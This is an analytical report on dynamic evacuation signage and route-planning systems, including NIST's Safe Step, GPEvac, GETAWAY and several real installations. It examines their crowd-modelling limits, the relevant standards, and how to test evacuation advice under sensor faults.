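γ is a number just below 1 that gives later scores slightly less weight. Suppose someone is standing at a junction. The left corridor leads to the nearest exit and contains a little smoke, which adds 0.02 to the person's FED. In earlier simulated fires, the smoke there thickened and the rest of the route added another 0.50. The right corridor is longer but adds only 0.05 in total. If the score is simply minus the dose and γ is close to 1, the network learns a value of about −0.52 for left and −0.05 for right, so it sends the person right.

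The training fires come from NIST's fire simulator. In a real emergency, according to NIST, the planner would use the building's sensor readings to keep updating its advice as the fire developed, without needing to run a simulation. That works only if the fire's spread can be predicted from the readings. In *A Deep Learning-based Approach for Unsafe Area Prediction in Building Fire Evacuation*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained another network to predict unsafe areas from a series of temperature readings, and a case study suggested that this is feasible.

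Fang and colleagues compared Safe Step with Dijkstra's algorithm in two test cases. Safe Step's route reduced fractional effective dose (FED) by about 62% in one case, and in the other it found a usable route where Dijkstra's algorithm failed. On a more complex floor plan, Safe Step consistently found routes with lower FED from different starting points.

The value of a 62% reduction depends on the starting dose. A fall from 1.0 to 0.38 would cut the share of people likely to be incapacitated from half to roughly one in six, but a fall from 0.05 to 0.02 would make almost no difference. The comparison also favours Safe Step, because Dijkstra's algorithm used only the current state of the building. An ordinary route search can also use a fire forecast, for example with a time-expanded network. The tests therefore show that forecasting helps, but not that a neural network is the best way to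 use a forecast.

Safe Step also plans for one person at a time. Suppose a lone walker would get an FED of 0.1 using the far exit and 0.3 using the near one, so Safe Step sends 120 people to the far exit. They arrive together, the exit lets through one person a second, and the air there adds 0.2 to each waiting person's FED every minute. The last person waits almost two minutes and leaves with an FED of about 0.5. Everyone from the 62nd person on gets a higher dose than a lone walker would have got at the near exit.

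NIST's researchers plan to address this with a model that treats each occupant as a separate agent, so the planner can spread people between exits and keep some entrances clear for firefighters. They also want to extend Safe Step beyond a single storey. It currently leaves out stairs, which are often the bottleneck in tall buildings. They expect technology like this to start appearing in five to ten years, and say widespread use will depend on regulatory approval, reliability tests and integration with existing safety systems.

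### A planner trained on school shootings

*GPEvac*, from September 2026, describes a planner that guides many people at once, though away from a shooter rather than a fire. It represents a school as a graph of rooms and hallway sections. At each step, a neural network scores every way out of each occupied room and sends the next group of people to one neighbouring place or tells them to stay. Its inputs include the number of people in the room and nearby, travel times, and the distances to exits and to the shooter.

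The simulation includes queues. Only a limited number of people can cross a link in a given time, so the others wait in the room. The planner has no separate penalty for congestion, but it loses points at every time step:

time penalty = R × (0.1 + share of people still inside)

R is a weight the designers choose. If a bottleneck keeps 30 of 100 people inside for 20 extra steps, the penalty grows by 20 × 0.4 × R, or 8R. The planner can learn to avoid such delays. It also receives a penalty for each person close to the shooter.

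The queues are not very realistic, however, because the capacity of a link depends on its travel time, so a long corridor passes fewer people than a short one. In a real building, capacity depends on width. *GPEvac* also lists capacity constraints as future work, so its rooms and hallways can apparently hold any number of people.

The planner learned on two school layouts, one with strict bottlenecks and one with several alternative routes. The researchers then tested it on 32 new starting situations in each of the same two schools. For comparison, they used shortest-path guidance and a simple rule: take a route to an exit if it stays far enough from the shooter, and otherwise move away or hide. They trained the planner ten times because the results varied:

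| Method | Average time in the same room as the shooter (steps) | Time to the end of the evacuation (steps) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest path | 1.27 | 102 |
| Simple rule | 0.52 | 133 |
| *GPEvac*, median of ten training runs | 0.50 | 177 |
| *GPEvac*, best training run | 0.43 | 132 |

The shortest path emptied the schools fastest but exposed people to the shooter most. Much of the reduction in exposure came from making any attempt to avoid the shooter, which the simple rule also did. The median version of the learned planner exposed people only slightly less than the rule did, and was much slower. None of the methods it was compared with counted queues, so the results don't show whether it spreads a crowd better than capacity reservation would.

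Parts of the design could be reused for fires. The same network works for both schools, and an ordinary processor can update routes in a graph of 1,600 places in about an eighth of a second. Designers could replace the distance to the shooter with a forecast of toxic exposure. But the learned routes would not carry over. Smoke can stay in a room and spread to several rooms at once, whereas a gunman who leaves a room no longer threatens people there. Someone who hides may avoid a gunman but run out of clean air in a fire.

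When the researchers gave avoiding the shooter 20 times as much weight relative to reaching an exit, people ended up much more exposed to the threat because the planner kept them hidden for too long. A fire planner that puts too much weight on avoiding immediate smoke exposure could similarly hold people in a clear room until their only exit is blocked.

### Do other learned planners model the crowd?

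*GPEvac* reports that DRAGON, a 2026 learned planner for buildings, optimises individual routes without coordinating the whole evacuation. Such a planner has the same problem as Safe Step when many people request routes at once.

In *An effective control of large systems of active particles*, Klepach, Nuzhin and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to lead people out of a dark or smoky room. In their model, each person within the robot's range moves in a direction between the robot's and their neighbours'. People outside that range follow only their neighbours, with some random variation. The robot earns points whenever someone enters a zone near the exit, with more points for earlier arrivals. Standard reinforcement learning gave poor results, so they added artificial forces to help the robot find a good strategy.

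The simulation captures how people copy one another, but the room has only one exit, and once people enter the zone around it, they walk straight out at constant speed. No queue can form, so a robot that leads everyone to the door at the same moment gets a high score, even though the crowd might jam a real door.

### GETAWAY leaves the choice to a person

A European project called GETAWAY, which ran from 2011 to 2014, built a more complete system than any of these learned planners. The flashing signs at Sant Cugat station were part of it. Galea and colleagues describe how its decision engine chooses a plan:

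1. Cameras count the people on the platform and show where they are, while fire detectors report smoke, heat and toxic gases.
2. The engine compares the detector readings with a library of fires that the researchers simulated in advance, and picks the closest match.
3. An evacuation simulator starts with the current crowd and the matching fire, and tests a list of prepared evacuation plans.
4. The engine ranks the plans by expected deaths and injuries, evacuation time, distance, use of stairs and other factors.
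5. A human controller chooses one, and the signs change to match.

Unlike Safe Step, GETAWAY simulates what happens when the whole crowd follows a plan. But it can choose only from the plans on its list, and two fires that look alike in the first minute can develop differently, for example if someone opens a door.

The engine also has to finish quickly. *Emergency signage system to support security in European rail stations during emergencies*, a summary from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, reports that simulations ran three times faster than real time. At that speed, an 83-second evacuation like the one at Sant Cugat would take 28 seconds to simulate. CFPA Europe allows staff two to five minutes to check a warning before the general alarm. In that time, a computer testing one plan after another could compare about four to ten plans. A larger building with dozens of plans would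 need several computers or a faster simulator.

The researchers tested the engine with a simulated fire detection system and a hypothetical luggage fire near the ticket office. The published Sant Cugat results do not show whether the engine chose the best plan.

Having a person make the final choice offers some protection against a faulty sensor, because a controller who sees on camera that the recommended stair is full of smoke can reject the plan. But nobody can check a crowd simulation by eye in a few seconds, so the controller will probably accept most rankings. The controller also has to be at the desk, and any hesitation leaves people less time to get out.

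### What buildings have installed

Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Improving wayfinding in complex environments*, an article by an engineer at the design firm Arup, describes three installations. At Sky's broadcasting campus in Isleworth, England, up to 2,970 people on the upper floors of one building depend on open stairs. Fire simulations showed that smoke could make several of these stairs unusable but leave others available, so the designers put signs at the stair entrances. Staff watch the smoke detectors from a command centre and switch on "do not enter" messages by hand.

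According to the same article, the Pentagon installed dynamic signs linked to a real-time evacuation model in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Frankfurt Airport uses dynamic signs to help passengers find their way and to reduce crowding at checkpoints. The Pentagon system sounds closest to the planners that researchers are developing, but the article gives no details of how its model works or how well it performs. Everyday use at an airport gives operators practice in spreading a crowd, though passengers who risk only a missed flight may respond differently from people in a fire.

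Manufacturers have also taken up the Sant Cugat design. Evaclite in Britain and Clevertronics in Australia sell signs based on it, according to *Fire Safety Engineering Group (FSEG) evacuation research*, the University of Greenwich's submission to a national assessment of research. The fact that the signs are on sale does not show that buyers use them with a decision engine.

schadenprisma's *Dynamische Evakuierung* (2025), written by an employee of a German sign manufacturer, explains how a typical German system works. When a detector responds, the signs close off the part of the building it covers and direct everyone else around it. People inside the affected part get directions along the shortest way out. The signs adjust once and then stay as they are, so designers use them where they don't expect the danger to spread beyond one fire or smoke compartment, a part of the building that walls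 and doors are meant to seal off.

Such a system can keep people out of smoke, but it does not count them. More advanced designs would add cameras or gas sensors, detect queues and keep changing the signs during the evacuation. According to schadenprisma, these designs existed only as a concept as of 2025, and nobody was selling them. The Pentagon's system may be an exception because it is custom-made, or the Arup engineer may have used "real-time" more loosely.

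### When signs replace a staircase

German law lets building owners leave out other fire protection if they install changeable signs and the building authority agrees that the result is equally safe. The Bautzen memorial, a former prison, was supposed to get a voice alarm during renovation, but visible loudspeakers would have spoiled the historic cell block. The owners installed changeable signs instead, which also meant they didn't have to build a second outdoor staircase.

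ZVEI's *Neue Konzepte für richtungsvariable Sicherheitsbeleuchtung* (2022), a brochure from the German electrical industry's association, gives another example, a listed office building with one staircase in the centre and another on the right. The central staircase had wooden steps and panelling. The original plan added a stair tower on the left, but the owners used changeable signs instead. If the central staircase burns, the signs send people from the left half of the building to the staircase on the right. ZVEI writes that this achieves the same level of protection at a much lower cost.

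That may be true for keeping people out of smoke, but without the tower the building has less stair capacity. Suppose 200 people are on one floor, and each staircase passes 0.91 people a second, like the office stair described earlier. With the tower, two staircases remain when the central one burns, and an even split would get everyone through in about 110 seconds. Without it, everyone has to use one staircase, which takes 220 seconds, and no sign can make up the difference. With only 20 people on the floor, the queue would hardly matter and the signs might be a good substitute for the tower.

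The building authority should therefore ask for a crowd calculation before it accepts signs in place of a staircase. The calculation should assume that the largest remaining crowd arrives together at the staircase still in use, since the signs will direct people to do so.

### What the standards require

*Lighting Applications* (2024), a specification from the European standards committee CEN, covers emergency lighting with signs that can change. The signs may either change only at the start of an evacuation or keep changing as conditions develop. CEN approved the specification provisionally for an initial three years, and conflicting national standards may stay in force.

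If the control unit fails, the specification requires the signs either to keep their last message or to return to their original one, depending on the building's risk assessment. Neither option is safe in every fire. If a sign keeps pointing east and smoke later reaches the east stair, it will send people into the smoke. A sign that returns to its original message may point towards the fire that made the system change it. All the signs must also remain consistent, which matters because two signs pointing at each other could trap people between them.

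CEN's specification does not cover requirements for other systems connected to the lighting, such as a separate people counter, fire detector or route planner. An inspector could therefore confirm that a sign shows the arrow it was set to show, even if nobody has checked whether that arrow leads to an overcrowded stair.

Germany has a broader standard for the complete system, DIN's *Dynamische und Adaptive Fluchtweglenkung* (2023). It covers planning, installation, commissioning, acceptance and maintenance, and requires planners to document their guidance concept. The acceptance check covers the technical functions and whether the system matches the planning brief. Crowding and wrong advice do not appear among its headings. The check should cover a crowd limit if the designers think to include one in the brief.

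The German standard covers systems that keep adapting during a fire, but only in an informative annex that sets no requirements. According to DIN's *Dynamic and adaptive escape routing*, the committee responsible for the standard is dormant, so a binding version of the annex does not seem close.

Britain's national standards body, BSI (2025), has revised BS 5266-1, its code of practice for emergency lighting. The new edition adds local area lighting, for people who may stay in a building during a power cut, and standby lighting, which lets them carry on working. BSI also publishes the European specification for changeable signs, which excludes connected systems.

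American rules concentrate on the equipment too. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Releases AI Model for Fire Evacuation* (2026) lists UL 924, a standard for emergency lighting and power equipment, among those that would support a system like Safe Step. Equipment that meets UL 924 can satisfy the fire and building codes, but this doesn't show that a planner gives good advice. According to Consulting-Specifying Engineer, many codes have not adopted dynamic signs, so designers may have to install ordinary exit signs and supplement them with dynamic ones. People could then see conflicting signs.

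ANSI says "Predictive fire evacuations are now a reality", but NIST describes Safe Step as early research. ANSI also notes that an international committee is still developing standards for the functional safety of AI, meaning whether a system stays safe when part of it fails or behaves unexpectedly. These standards could help regulators test the software behind the signs, but regulators would still need a test specific to evacuation.

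### A perfect record in real fires?

ZVEI claims in its brochure that in real fires where buildings used dynamic guidance, 100% of people got out by themselves and without injury. It attributes this figure to a study of fire losses published by vfdb (2020), the German fire protection association.

ZVEI doesn't give the number of fires or people behind the figure. If there were ten such fires and nobody was hurt, the true share of fires with injuries could still be as high as about one in four. ZVEI also doesn't compare these buildings with similar ones that had fixed signs. In many building fires, everybody gets out unhurt whatever the signs show, and owners who pay for dynamic signs may also have better alarms and more sprinklers. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the signs saved anyone, and no evidence about crowding.

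The accounts of Isleworth, the Pentagon, Frankfurt and Bautzen include no results from a fire either. They show that organisations consider the technology useful enough to install, but not how many people it helps to escape.

### Testing the advice as well as the signs

A convincing test would have to include wrong information, because a system that works with perfect sensors may fail with a broken one. In the earlier two-stair example, 200 people can reach stair A in 30 seconds or stair B in 60. Suppose a single smoke sensor decides whether the planner uses stair B. Anyone who finds smoke there walks back to the start and then to A:

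| Stair B | What the sensor reports | Advice | Last person out (seconds) | People sent into smoke |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | Clear | 115 to A, 85 to B | 144 | 0 |
| Clear | Smoke | Everyone to A | 229 | 0 |
| Full of smoke | Smoke | Everyone to A | 229 | 0 |
| Full of smoke | Clear | 115 to A, 85 to B | 234 | 85 |

A false alarm from the sensor adds 85 seconds to the evacuation but sends nobody into smoke. If the sensor misses real smoke, the evacuation takes only five seconds longer than with correct advice, but 85 people walk up to a smoke-filled stair and have to turn back. Tests therefore have to measure both clearance time and exposure. Clearance time alone would barely reflect the missed smoke, which is the more dangerous error, and exposure alone would not reflect the delay from a false alarm.

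The same exercise should cover a full building and a nearly empty one, signs that freeze halfway through, and both low and high compliance. It should also include a realistic unguided crowd for comparison.

Averages can also hide harm to some evacuees. *GPEvac* warns that a planner trained to reduce total exposure could learn to sacrifice a small group to protect the majority. A test report should therefore give the results for the worst-off floor or group, and separately for people who move slowly. *GPEvac* also warns that regulators may find it hard to certify a network whose decisions nobody can explain.

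Simulations can cover thousands of such cases, but they can't reveal a mistake that the planner and the simulator share. Drills would show whether real people form the queues the planner predicted. Operators could also record what the sensors reported, what the signs showed and which way people went each time an alarm sounded. Serious fires are rare in any one building, so operators would have to pool their records to study them. Even false alarms would show whether the system counts people correctly and whether its advice arrives before people choose an exit.
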